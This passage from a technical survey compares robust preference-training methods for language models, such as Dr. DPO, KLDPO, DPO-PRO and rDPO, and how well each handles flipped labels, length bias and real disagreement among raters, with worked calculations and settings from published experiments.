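between a lower bound and an upper bound. If people's true preference is close to even, the best τ is the lower bound, and if it is clear, the best τ is the upper bound. The best margin is τ times the ordinary log-odds. Take bounds of 0.1 and 5 and ρ₀ = 0.1, which puts the dividing line at a preference of about 72%. A 60% preference then gets a margin of 0.04 instead of 0.41, and a 90% preference gets 11 instead of 2.2.

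So the method shrinks the close calls, as DPO-PRO does, and stretches the clear ones, which no other robust method here does. With single yes-or-no labels and margins between about 0.1 and 4.7 in size, the formula gives a constant pull of 0.28 for every pair the model agrees with and 0.72 for every pair it contradicts. In the two-pair dataset, the contradicted pair therefore pulls 2.6 times as hard as the other, compared with 6.6 times under DPO. Dr. DPO has a similar ratio at its default setting, but it gets there by weakening the pull of the contradicted pair, while this method mainly keeps pulling on the pair the model has already learned. If that pair's label is flipped, the model goes on learning the error long after DPO's pull would have faded.

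Hong and colleagues applied the method to a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters. On a summarization dataset where annotators had rated their confidence from 1 to 4, pairs with higher ratings received larger scales on average, as intended. In dialogue comparisons judged by Claude 2, a variant with a smoother limit on τ won 56.0% against the model before preference training, and DPO won 53.4%. In three simulated robot tasks, the method earned more reward than standard training, but the labels there came from the true reward function, so none were wrong.

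## Which label errors each formulation guards against

A robust method can protect against wrong labels only if the distributions it allows include one with the errors removed or corrected. For the reweighting methods, the ball must be large enough to include such a distribution, and the size needed depends on the share and pattern of the errors.

### How far away the clean data are

Suppose a share ε of the pairs is mislabeled. Reweighting can give these pairs zero weight and spread their weight evenly over the rest, but it cannot reverse their labels. Each remaining pair then has 1/(1 − ε) times its original weight. The KL divergence of the new weights from the original ones is the logarithm of this factor, −log(1 − ε).

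| Share of labels flipped | KL, −log(1 − ε) | Chi-squared, ε/(1 − ε) | Total variation, ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.357 | 0.429 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.511 | 0.667 | 0.40 |

These distances are the same whether the flips are random, fall on near ties, or all favour the longer answer. The pattern does affect which pairs remain after the flipped ones are dropped. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of prompt, dropping them leaves fewer pairs of that kind, so the remaining labels cover a different mix of prompts.

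Keeping the mix of pairs unchanged means multiplying the weights of each kind's correct labels by 1/(1 − ε), where ε is that kind's flip rate. The KL divergence is then the average of −log(1 − ε) over all kinds of pair. If half the pairs have a 40% flip rate and the other half have none, only dropping the flipped pairs gives a divergence of 0.223, and also keeping the mix gives 0.255. Uneven noise always gives a larger divergence than even noise at the same overall rate. If one kind of pair is always mislabelled, the divergence is infinite, because that kind has no correct labels to reweight.

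One-sided errors distort the data differently. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, mistaken one, but 30 of those 70 are swayed by length and vote for the long one. The dataset shows 40 votes for the accurate answer and 60 against. Dropping the 30 wrong votes leaves 40 against 30, which is 57% for the accurate answer, although every remaining vote is correct. Restoring the true 70% means raising the total weight of the 40 votes to 0.7, which costs

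0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) = 0.184.

The next table applies this calculation to four cases, assuming the whole dataset consists of many votes on pairs like the one described. It also gives the radius that the two per-pair label methods would need. This radius is the change in vote share for TPO's label term, and the squared change divided by q(1 − q) for DPO-PRO, where q is the recorded vote share.

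| Case | True share | Recorded share | KL ball | TPO label term | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips at 20% | 95% | 77% | 0.123 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Flips at 45% on a near-tie | 55% | 50.5% | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.008 |
| Length bias | 70% | 40% | 0.184 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Real disagreement | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A very small radius is enough to guard against near-tie errors, even at a flip rate of 45%, because these errors barely change the vote share. Real disagreement requires no radius because the recorded votes are already correct.

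### Coverage and recovery

If a pessimistic ball contains the clean distribution, the loss on clean data cannot exceed the worst loss in the ball. Training minimises that worst loss, but in doing so it fits the model to the worst distribution in the ball, which is usually not the clean one.

A fully flexible model can fit any vote share q exactly, but its loss is then still −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), the entropy of the vote, which is highest at an even split. For such a model, pessimistic training therefore ends at the distribution in the ball with the highest entropy, and optimistic training at the one with the lowest. When all pairs have the same vote share, these are the distributions in the ball with the shares closest to 50% and furthest from it.

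Suppose everyone prefers response A and 10% of the labels are flipped. A KL ball needs a radius of 0.105 to include the clean share of 100%. A ball of that size also includes shares as low as 74%, so the pessimistic model gives A a probability of 74%, while plain DPO gives it 90%. At a 20% flip rate, the required radius is 0.223, which is also the KL divergence of an even split from the observed 80% share, −½ log(4 × 0.8 × 0.2). At that flip rate or higher, any pessimistic KL ball large enough to contain the clean data leaves a flexible model with a margin of zero on every pair. The model is then guaranteed a loss of at most 0.69, which it already had before training.

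The optimistic version of the same ball recovers the true share of 100%, but only because the example assumed that everyone agrees. If the true share is 70%, uniform flips at 20% reduce the observed share to 62%, and an optimistic ball of radius 0.223 raises that to 91%.

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO against only one kind of label error, uniform flips. They reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels in Anthropic-HH, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. With no added flips, DPO scored 63.6% and Dr. DPO 66.2%. With 40% of labels flipped, they scored 55.2% and 58.8%. Most of Dr. DPO's advantage was therefore present without added flips. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors already in the dataset, which is plausible, but the method may also help for reasons unrelated to noise. Their other measure, how often GPT-4 preferred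 the model's answer to the dataset's preferred one, is harder to interpret because Dr. DPO's score rose from 56.7% to 61.7% as the share of flipped labels increased.

### Errors near ties

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* applies its near-tie formula to labels that compare two pairs. The same formula can be applied to a choice between two responses. If raters choose the better response with probability σ(gap/T), the recorded log-odds are the true log-odds divided by T, for both easy and hard pairs. At T = 2, a true 95% preference is recorded as 81% and a true 60% preference as 55%.

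Optimistic reweighting at β' = 2 undoes this exactly for every pair by doubling a flexible model's log-odds, but it cannot correct uniform flips exactly. Halving DPO's β has the same effect in this idealised case, so the correction doesn't require a robust method. Pessimistic reweighting at τ = 1 halves the log-odds again, leaving probabilities of 68% and 53%.

DPO-PRO hedges most on pairs that are close to a tie. At ρ = 0.1 it treats the 55% pair as a tie and gives the 81% pair a probability of 69%. Treating the 55% pair as a tie raises the loss only slightly, from 0.688 for a model that fits the preference exactly to 0.693. The larger risk is that a model trained on one vote per pair memorises the errors in those votes. DPO-PRO helps with this only if the soft labels are near one half where people are unsure.

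### A length bias that outvotes the truth

In the length example, the true preference for the accurate answer is 70%, but the recorded preference is 40%. The table shows what a flexible model learns about this pair from many such votes.

| Method | Margin for the accurate answer | Probability it gives that answer | Loss on the true preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the true preferences | 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 |
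| DPO | −0.41 | 40% | 0.79 |
| Pessimistic, τ = 1 | −0.20 | 45% | 0.74 |
| Pessimistic, KL radius 0.184 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Optimistic, β' = 2 | −0.81 | 31% | 0.94 |

No method restores the right sign. Pessimistic reweighting and label uncertainty make the model less wrong, and at best indifferent, while optimistic reweighting makes it more confident in the mistaken answer. The votes would be exactly the same if 40% of people really did prefer the accurate answer, so a method that uses only these votes cannot distinguish that case from this one.

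The pessimistic ball of radius 0.184 contains the true distribution but still produces a tie. Setting τ = 1 corresponds to a radius of only 0.005 here, which is too small to contain the true distribution. An optimistic ball of radius 0.184 contains both a 70% share and a 12.5% share for the accurate answer. The 12.5% share has lower entropy, so a model that starts from a margin of zero ends up assigning the accurate answer a probability of 12.5%.

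*ROPO* argues that uniform noise is a sufficient model for preference pairs, because swapping the positions of the two responses also swaps the correct label. This argument holds for raters who favour whichever answer comes first, but not for raters who favour longer answers, since a long answer is still long after the swap.

### Learning the rule from other pairs

A real model does not fit each pair separately, so correct votes on some pairs can offset mistaken votes on others. Suppose 80% of the pairs have answers of equal length, and 70% of their votes go to the accurate one. The other 20% pair a short, accurate answer with a long, mistaken one, and only 40% of their votes go to the accurate one. If accuracy is the only feature the model can use, it must apply the same margin to every pair. Overall, 64% of the votes go to the accurate answer, which gives a margin of 0.58, so the model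 favours the accurate answer even on the pairs where most votes were wrong. It would continue to do so until those pairs made up two-thirds of the data.

A language model can also detect length, so with enough training it will learn that long answers are an exception to the rule. The weighting affects how quickly this happens. The table shows the average pull on the length-biased pairs when the margin is 0.58, with the weights rescaled to average 1. A negative pull moves the model towards the long, mistaken answer.

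| Method | Pull on the length-biased pairs |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic, τ = 1 | −0.42 |
| DPO | −0.24 |
| Optimistic, β' = 1 | −0.09 |
| Optimistic, β' = 0.5 | +0.03 |

The model learns the length bias fastest under pessimistic reweighting. Optimistic reweighting resists the bias, and at β' = 0.5 it pushes the model further towards the accurate answer. It can therefore protect against a length bias if the biased labels are exceptions to a rule the model has already learned, but it makes the bias worse if those labels dominate from the start. It would also suppress a real exception, such as a type of prompt on which people do want a longer answer.

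Another way to recover is to learn the pattern of the errors. FA-DPO, the method of Xu, Ye and colleagues, trains a small model of flip probabilities alongside the language model. When this small model estimates that a label is more likely wrong than right, FA-DPO can train in the opposite direction. Their simulation scored each pair with a randomly initialised function of its features and flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold. Because this always flips some kinds of pair and never flips others, the distance that holds the mix of pairs fixed is infinite, and no reweighting ball contains the clean data.

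Without added label flips, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback ranked 68.2% of clean test pairs correctly. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO's accuracy fell to 51.9%, about the level of guessing, while FA-DPO scored 70.8%. Corrections that assume one flip rate for all pairs scored no more than 53.9%. Xu, Ye and colleagues did not test any distributionally robust method.

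The test favours FA-DPO because the simulated errors follow the same form of rule that it learns. Warming up the flip model also mattered. On a second dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 77% to 85% without the warm-up and at least 96.8% with it.

FA-DPO is not designed for a bias towards longer answers, although it uses length. Its length features are the average length and the absolute difference in length, which are the same whichever response won. It can learn that pairs with very different lengths are often mislabelled, but not that the longer answer gets too many votes. In the example, the bias lowers an accurate answer's share of votes from 70% to 40% when that answer is shorter, and raises it from 70% to about 83% when it is longer. No flip rate produces this increase, because flips cannot make a majority larger.

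### One high loss, three explanations

A comparison pair can have a high loss because its label is flipped, because the pair is hard and the model has not learned it yet, or because the label reflects a minority view. Training should ignore or reverse flipped labels and fit hard pairs. How it should treat minority views depends on whom the model is meant to serve.

Optimistic reweighting lowers the weight of high-loss examples, which *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) describes as a heuristic based on the idea that such examples are more likely to be mislabelled. The size of the KL ball doesn't distinguish flipped labels from a real minority, since removing 20% of the data gives a KL distance of 0.223 in both cases.

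*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in classification. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier that relies on the background has a high loss on waterbirds photographed on land. Mislabelled images also have a high loss, so methods that give more weight to high-loss images give more weight to both kinds.

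Their solution replaces the loss with a score f that measures how poorly a training example matches a small, trusted set with clean labels and known subgroups. Each weight is proportional to exp(−f/τ), as in Dr. DPO but with a different score. They report that worst-subgroup accuracy holds up even when label errors are concentrated in minority subgroups, where an earlier method that corrects labels from similar examples does much worse. Nobody appears to have applied this to comparison pairs, and doing so would require a trusted set of pairs.

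For preference data, a more direct option is to have five new people judge the pair. If the label is flipped and 95% of people prefer the other response, at least four of the five will reject the label 98% of the time. If the pair is hard but the label is correct and 95% of people agree with it, at least four will confirm it 98% of the time. If the label records the view of a 20% minority, at least four will reject it 74% of the time, so five votes do not distinguish a minority view from a flipped label very well.

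Asking the original annotator again could separate label errors from real minority views, because someone who holds such a view should repeat it. This only works if annotators are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated in the PRISM dataset, and on about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. Inconsistency was typical, so removing a few careless annotators would not fix it.

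If the disagreement is real, reweighting changes how the loss is divided between the groups. Suppose 60% of users prefer one response and 40% prefer the other. A flexible model trained with DPO has a loss of 0.92 for the minority and 0.51 for the majority. Pessimistic reweighting at τ = 1 narrows the gap to 0.80 and 0.60, while optimistic reweighting at β' = 2 widens it to 1.18 and 0.37. DPO has the lowest average loss if future users are split the same way, so a pessimistic method is better only if the minority's share grows or the developer wants to give it more weight.

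### Where label errors concentrate

Recent studies of AI judges support the idea that errors concentrate on hard comparisons. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs on classifying answers to questions and found an average accuracy of 96.5%. Changing the underlying model changed accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average, but by 12.7 points on ambiguous items, where two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

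*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) reports that judges comparing chains of reasoning were mostly between 50% and 70% accurate. Pairs were much harder to judge when the same model had written both chains with similar length and style. Preference datasets often contain such pairs because developers commonly sample both responses from one model.

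A judge's confidence does not necessarily show which comparisons are hard. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared passages by their relevance to a query. They rarely preferred the worse passage, and on one test set they were right at least 85% of the time when they picked a winner. More often, they erred by declaring a tie. But their confidence was nearly the same whether they were right or wrong. Gemma's, for example, averaged 0.979 on correct judgments and 0.964 on incorrect ones.

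DPO-PRO relies on the soft label to show where the uncertainty is, which is a problem when a judge model is almost as confident in its wrong judgments as in its right ones. If a developer used that judge's confidences as soft labels with ρ = 0.1, the adversary would lower the average confidence to 0.93 for correct judgments and 0.91 for incorrect ones. The trained model would then learn the wrong labels with nearly the same confidence as the right ones. Counting votes from several different judge models would probably work better, since they disagree more on ambiguous items.

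In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) provide some support for optimistic reweighting. They had a language model label two preference datasets, trained a reward model on those labels, and ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. The language model's labels matched human labels steadily less often further down this ranking. They automatically reversed the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly and sent other doubtful pairs to people. This matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort.

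The result depends on the judge being roughly right to begin with, which they checked on a small sample of easy pairs. They also point out that a reward model may contradict a label because the pair conflicts with stronger patterns elsewhere in the data. The model could therefore contradict a correct label that goes against a length bias, and reversing that label automatically would strengthen the bias.

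The evidence on length is less consistent. In the multimodal benchmark, judges were still biased by length when one response was much longer. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 40 interview excerpts on which AI and human ratings differed most. In 10, the interviewee gave a short reply such as "mm-hmm", which the AI rated lower than people did on most measures. More of the excerpts (19) contained unexplained terms specific to a culture or setting. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge did worse on longer essays but worst on the shortest dialogues, with no consistent pattern across the other datasets. The effect of length may therefore need checking on each dataset.

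None of these studies measures how people's rate of labeling errors changes with how close the two responses are, so the near-tie pattern has better support for AI judges than for human raters.

### Formulations and error types

Jian and Yang classify robust methods by the kind of shift they model. They put KLDPO and WDPO under overall shift and Dr. DPO under preference-level shift, which includes both noisy labels and people with different preferences. Noisy labels and differing preferences call for opposite treatment, so the table below separates them. It assumes that the model learns from many similar pairs.

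| Formulation | Uniform flips | Errors near ties | Length or style errors | Real disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic reweighting (KLDPO) | Shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk | Shrinks margins further, at little cost on close calls | Softens the bias when it has a majority, but learns it faster when it is an exception | Protects a minority whose share may grow |
| Optimistic reweighting (Dr. DPO) | Best suited: offsets part of the shrinkage | Can restore margins, but at β' = 1 pulls hardest on ties | Strengthens the bias when it has a majority, but resists it when it is an exception | Overstates the majority and can erase the minority |
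| Label uncertainty with a fixed limit (TPO's label term) | Caps confidence in a flipped label, but shrinks margins | Treats small majorities as ties | Reduces the bias to a tie at best | Treats differences in taste as doubt about the label |
| Label uncertainty around a soft label (DPO-PRO) | Hedges close votes; no protection with one vote per pair | Best suited, if the soft labels show the uncertainty | Reduces a narrow bias to a tie; little protection if the judge is confidently biased | Treats close splits as ties |

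## Choosing the radius or the temperature

The theory of a KL method starts from the radius of the ball, but KLDPO and Dr. DPO take a temperature instead. Neither has an obvious value. A radius that suits the label errors in one dataset can be far too large or too small for another.

### From a radius to a temperature

The temperature that matches a radius ρ is the τ that minimises τρ + τ log(average of exp(loss/τ)), the earlier formula for the pessimistic KL ball. At high temperatures the second term is close to the mean loss plus V/(2τ), where V is the variance of the losses across pairs. That leaves τρ + V/(2τ) to minimise, and setting the derivative to zero gives

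τ = √(V / (2ρ)).

The temperature falls as the radius grows and rises as the losses become more spread out. The same formula holds for the optimistic ball, with β' in place of τ.

The losses in the two-pair dataset, 0.1 and 1.0, have a variance of 0.2025. The table gives the KL divergence each temperature uses and the temperature the formula returns for that divergence.

| Temperature | Actual KL radius | Temperature from the formula |
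|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The formula is accurate down to a temperature of about 1 but fails at 0.1, where it gives a radius of about 10, far above the two-pair limit of 0.693. Under the general condition that Xu and colleagues cite, the matching temperature is zero once the radius reaches −log κ, where κ is the share of the data with the highest loss. The adversary then puts all the weight on those pairs. For a batch of 128 with a single hardest pair, this happens at a radius of 4.85.

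Wu and colleagues state the formula as an exact equality for DPO's β rather than β', using the variance of the reward over responses from the reference model. They then extend the conclusion to β', arguing that a larger radius calls for a smaller β'. That direction is right, but the equality is exact only when the values follow a normal distribution.

When losses are skewed, as they usually are, the same temperature implies very different radii for pessimistic and optimistic reweighting. Suppose 90% of the pairs have a loss of 0.1 and 10% have a loss of 3. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives a radius of 0.38. The actual radius is 0.94 for pessimistic reweighting, which moves most of the weight onto the small high-loss group, and 0.08 for optimistic reweighting, which only takes weight off that group.

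### How the radius moves during training

A fixed temperature implies a radius that grows as the losses spread out. The table follows two pairs from the start of training.

| Losses of the two pairs | KL radius at τ = 1 | KL radius at τ = 0.1 | Temperature that would give a radius of 0.092 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 and 0.69 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 and 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
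| 0.02 and 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 3.3 |

If the model later fits every pair, the losses converge and the radius shrinks again. Holding the radius constant would mean solving for τ on every batch. The function to minimise is convex in τ, so a one-dimensional search would take very little compute. Mandal and colleagues' total variation method keeps its radius fixed. Xu and colleagues derive the worst-case weights from two conditions, that the weights sum to 1 and that their KL divergence equals ρ. The KLDPO algorithm drops the second condition and treats the temperature as a constant.

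A similar substitution affects TPO. In their convergence analysis, Jian and Yang give the prompt component both a radius and a penalty coefficient for moving a prompt's embedding, and they fix the coefficient. The radius then only adds a constant to each group's loss, so it can influence training only by changing which group has the highest loss.

### A radius from the amount of data

One principled choice from statistical theory is a radius that shrinks as the dataset grows. Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi developed it for chi-squared balls in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives* (2017). By the earlier formula for that ball, a radius of 2.7/n makes the worst-case average loss equal to the mean plus 1.64 standard errors, which is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true average loss. The equivalent KL radius is about 1.35/n.

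For the roughly 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, this gives a KL radius of about 0.00002. With a loss variance of 0.2, the matching temperature is about 67, which makes the objective nearly identical to ordinary DPO. The radius is so small because it accounts only for chance in which pairs were sampled. Collecting ten times as many pairs would cut it to a tenth but would leave a 20% label error rate unchanged. Reweighting that removes 20% of the pairs requires a KL radius of 0.223, about 10,000 times larger.

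The approximation behind WDPO also assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 to 40,000 pairs, 1/√n lies between 0.01 and 0.005, which matches the range that Xu and colleagues used. They do not claim to have derived the values this way, and the theory does not specify the constant in front of 1/√n.

KLDPO's error bound does not support the temperatures in use. The bound contains the factor exp(L/τ), where L is an upper limit on the loss. L is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because every pair has that loss before training. The factor is therefore at least 2^10, or about 1,000, at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.005 it is at least 2^200, so the bound would be uninformative for any dataset that anyone could collect.

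Wu and colleagues conclude from their bound that a smaller β' needs more data. With the sign corrected, the bound's sampling term does grow quickly as β' falls. For 10,000 pairs and losses between 0.1 and 1.0, it is 0.06 at β' = 1 and about 110 at β' = 0.1. This is a reason to be careful with low temperatures, but it does not identify a good value.

### A radius from the amount of noise

The alternative is to estimate how many labels are wrong and use the coverage radii from the previous section to choose a ball large enough to include the clean data. The estimate takes fairly little work. If a developer has 200 random pairs judged again and finds that 20% of the labels are wrong, the 95% interval is about 14% to 26%, which corresponds to a KL radius of 0.16 to 0.29. This assumes that the second judgments are correct. Converting the radius to a temperature requires the variance of the losses,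 which changes during training.

For DPO-PRO, one can choose the radius from the number of votes behind each soft label. The standard error of a vote share q from k votes is √(q(1 − q)/k), and the adversary may move the label by √(ρq(1 − q)), so ρ = 1/k allows one standard error. In the health programme experiment, Kim and colleagues asked the judge ten times about each pair and set ρ = 0.1 = 1/10. They do not mention this connection, and they kept the same value after adding noise to the labels. With ten votes, covering two standard errors would take ρ = 0.4. By the same rule, the three radii they tried on UltraFeedback correspond to 10, 33 and 125 votes per pair, although the soft labels there came from a reward model, not votes.

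A radius based on votes accounts only for the randomness of the votes. Asking a biased judge more often gives a more precise estimate of a biased preference. As in DPO-PRO, the adversary also cannot change the probability after a unanimous vote. Replacing q(1 − q) with p(1 − p) in the definition of the ball would fix this by making the allowed range a Wilson interval. The adversary could then lower the probability after a unanimous vote to 1/(1 + ρ), which is about 0.91 at ρ = 0.1.

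### Settings in the published experiments

None of the four papers used a radius or temperature calculated from the data.

| Method | Setting | Published values | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | β' | 1 by default, with 0.5 and 2 as examples of cautious and risk-tolerant values | Comparison of values on Anthropic-HH |
| KLDPO | τ | 0.05 and 0.1 (1B model), 0.005 (3B), 0.005 and 0.01 (8B) | None given |
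| WDPO | ρ | 0.005 and 0.01 (1B), 0.005 (3B) | None given |
| DPO-PRO | ρ | 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1 (UltraFeedback), 0.1 (health programme) | All three reported for UltraFeedback |
| TPO label term | ρ | 0.01 and 0.05 (1B), 0.005 and 0.01 (8B) | Benchmark scores reported for each |

KLDPO's much smaller temperatures are not directly comparable with Dr. DPO's default of 1, because the strength of the reweighting also depends on DPO's β. Near the start of training, the loss is about 0.69 − βΔ/2, where Δ is the change in the relative log-probability of the two responses since training began. Each unit of Δ therefore changes the logarithm of a pair's weight by β/(2τ). Xu and colleagues used β = 0.01 for the Llama models, so this rate is 0.05 at τ = 0.1 and 1 at τ = 0.005. Wu and colleagues used β = 0.1 on Anthropic-HH, which gives 0.05 at β' = 1. KLDPO at τ = 0.1 and Dr. DPO at its default therefore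 start out equally strong, but they shift weight in opposite directions. A published temperature is best copied together with its β.

Wu and colleagues also trained on Anthropic-HH with different shares of flipped labels and several values of β'. The value that gave the highest accuracy on held-out pairs fell as the share of flipped labels rose. They plot the curves without tabulating them, and their text gives only the direction of the trend. They recommend β' = 1 as a compromise but concede that other applications may need a search.

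The default of β' = 1 did well on other data without further tuning. On Reddit post summaries, Dr. DPO's win rate was 6 to 25 percentage points higher than DPO's, depending on how randomly the models sampled their responses. When 5% to 15% of the tokens in Anthropic-HH were masked or replaced, Dr. DPO improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Neither test added flipped labels, so the results support β' = 1 as a general default but don't show how well it works under heavy label noise.

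In another of their experiments, they replaced the KL penalty that keeps DPO close to its reference model with a different divergence and tuned β. The win rate on Anthropic-HH rose from 41% at β = 0.1 to 58% at β = 0.000001. Dr. DPO, with the KL penalty and default settings, scored 57% on the same measure. A robust method with a tuned temperature should therefore be compared with a baseline whose β was also tuned, since tuning only one of them makes the comparison weak evidence.

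### What the batch size changes

Training normalises the weights within each batch, so the batch size affects the strength of the reweighting. With a batch of one, the KLDPO and Dr. DPO losses reduce to the ordinary DPO loss. At high temperatures, the extra term in the objective is proportional to the variance within the batch, which for a batch of size n averages (n − 1)/n of the variance across the dataset. A batch of 2 therefore applies on average half the intended reweighting, a batch of 4 three quarters, and a batch of 64 about 98%.

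Because Kim and colleagues' experiment used batches of two, the reweighting in the Dr. DPO baseline could have only about half its normal effect. Flipped labels would also have kept some weight even if the model had identified all of them, because at a 20% flip rate one batch in 25 contains two flipped pairs, and the weights in that batch must still sum to the usual total.

At low temperatures the batch size matters much more. With τ = 0.005, a loss gap of 0.05 gives a weight ratio of exp(10), or about 22,000. Suppose the losses in a batch of 128 are spread evenly between 0.65 and 0.75, as they might be early in training. The hardest pair then gets about 19 times its ordinary weight, and the 15 hardest pairs together get 90% of the total weight. At τ = 0.1, the hardest pair in the same batch gets only 2.7 times the weight of the easiest.

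As the temperature approaches zero, each training step fits only the hardest pair in its batch. The batch size then controls how strongly training concentrates on hard pairs, as the radius otherwise would. The hardest of 128 random pairs usually has a loss in the top 1% of the dataset, while the harder of two has, on average, a higher loss than two thirds of the dataset. If 1% of the labels are badly wrong, a batch of 128 will usually contain at least one of them, and that pair may receive most of the weight.

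Splitting a batch across machines reduces the number of pairs weighted together unless the code gathers the losses first, as KLDPO's does. In the emotion experiment, Xu and colleagues reached a batch size of 64 by accumulating gradients over two steps, but they do not say whether the weights cover all 64 pairs or 32 at a time. Dr. DPO's one line of code averages over whichever pairs the function receives. Wu and colleagues trained on four GPUs and do not mention gathering the losses. Groups of 16 would make little difference at β' = 1 but could change the results at 0.1. A running average of exp(−loss/β') over recent batches would make the method less sensitive to the batch size.

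### Tuning on held-out labels

Most developers would pick the temperature by training several models and comparing them on held-out pairs. But the held-out labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels and contain the same errors.

If the label errors are uniform flips at rate ε, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a. The models' ranking stays the same, but the differences shrink. At a 40% flip rate, the 3.6-point lead that Dr. DPO had over DPO in Wu and colleagues' test would appear as 0.7 points. If the two models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, detecting a 3.6-point gap at two standard errors takes about 600 correctly labelled pairs, or about 15,000 pairs if 40% of the labels are flipped.

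Comparing held-out loss instead of accuracy can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels turns a true 95% preference into a recorded 77%. A flexible model trained with DPO learns the 77%, while Dr. DPO at β' = 1.7 recovers about 95%.

| Held-out labels | DPO loss of the model trained with DPO | DPO loss of the model trained with Dr. DPO, β' = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, with flips | 0.54 | 0.73 |
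| Correct | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Tuning the temperature to minimise the loss on the recorded labels would raise it until the reweighting disappeared, because a model that matches the proportions of those labels has the lowest possible loss on them.

Biased labels also make held-out accuracy misleading. In the earlier length example, a model that prefers the short, accurate answer agrees with 40% of the held-out votes, and a model that prefers the long, mistaken one agrees with 60%, so tuning on accuracy would select the biased model.

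The published experiments do not face this problem because the researchers evaluated against better labels than they trained on. Wu and colleagues flipped only the training labels, so their test labels contain any errors already in Anthropic-HH but none of the added ones. They describe no separate validation set for choosing β'. Kim and colleagues evaluated with the reward model that had defined the true preferences. The ρ with the highest win rate under that model rose from 0.008 with little or no noise to 0.1 with heavy noise. A developer with only noisy labels could not choose β' or ρ this way.

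KLDPO prepares the model for future users whose preferences differ from those in the training data, so held-out data that resemble the training data will tend to favour a high temperature, where the method is close to DPO. A useful validation set would have to resemble those users, and a developer who had one could train on some of it directly. Xu and colleagues report Open LLM Leaderboard results at two temperatures for each of the 1B and 8B models. For both models, the instruction-following scores at the two temperatures differ by three points. Choosing the better temperature after seeing these scores would overstate the gain on the same benchmark.

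TPO has separate radii for groups, prompts and labels, which multiplies the number of training runs needed to search over them. Trying four values of each would take 64 runs, even if every group shared the same prompt and label radii.

### Whether the methods avoid estimating noise

Wu and colleagues present Dr. DPO as a way to handle wrong labels without explicitly estimating the noise. They consider such estimation resource-intensive and likely to miss complex errors. Kim and colleagues argue similarly against methods that assume a particular noise model.

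The claim holds for a fixed default. At β' = 1, Dr. DPO beat DPO on Anthropic-HH by 2.6 to 4.1 points of accuracy at every flip rate from 0% to 40%, without using the rate as an input. The earlier argument about symmetric losses supports this for uniform flips, since it does not require the rate either.

It does not hold for the best temperature. If the best β' falls as the noise rises, choosing it well requires some knowledge of the noise, and the same is true of DPO-PRO's ρ. Tuning provides this knowledge only if the held-out labels are clean. The 600 correctly labelled pairs in the earlier calculation would identify the better model. If they came from the same dataset, comparing their new labels with the recorded ones would also estimate a 40% flip rate with a standard error of about two points. A developer who can tune the temperature reliably can therefore estimate the flip rate with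 the same data. The remaining advantage of a temperature is that it does not commit the developer to a single flip rate for every pair.

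## Comparison with corrections that assume a flip rate

KLDPO and Dr. DPO start from a set of datasets near the recorded one. A flip-rate correction instead assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being reversed. One such correction is cDPO, whose loss is nearly the same as a worst-case loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced the other main one, rDPO (robust DPO), which changes the loss in the opposite direction.

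### An unbiased loss

rDPO needs a loss that training can compute from the recorded label, but whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Call it R(m). If the correct label has margin m, training sees m with probability 1 − ε and −m with probability ε, so R has to satisfy

(1 − ε) R(m) + ε R(−m) = loss(m).

The same must hold when the other response is the correct winner:

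(1 − ε) R(−m) + ε R(m) = loss(−m).

Solving these two equations for R(m) gives

R(m) = [(1 − ε) loss(m) − ε loss(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Reversing a label changes the DPO loss by exactly the margin, so this simplifies to

R(m) = loss(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] × m.

The method follows a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues on binary classification with noisy labels. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite that paper for their noise model.

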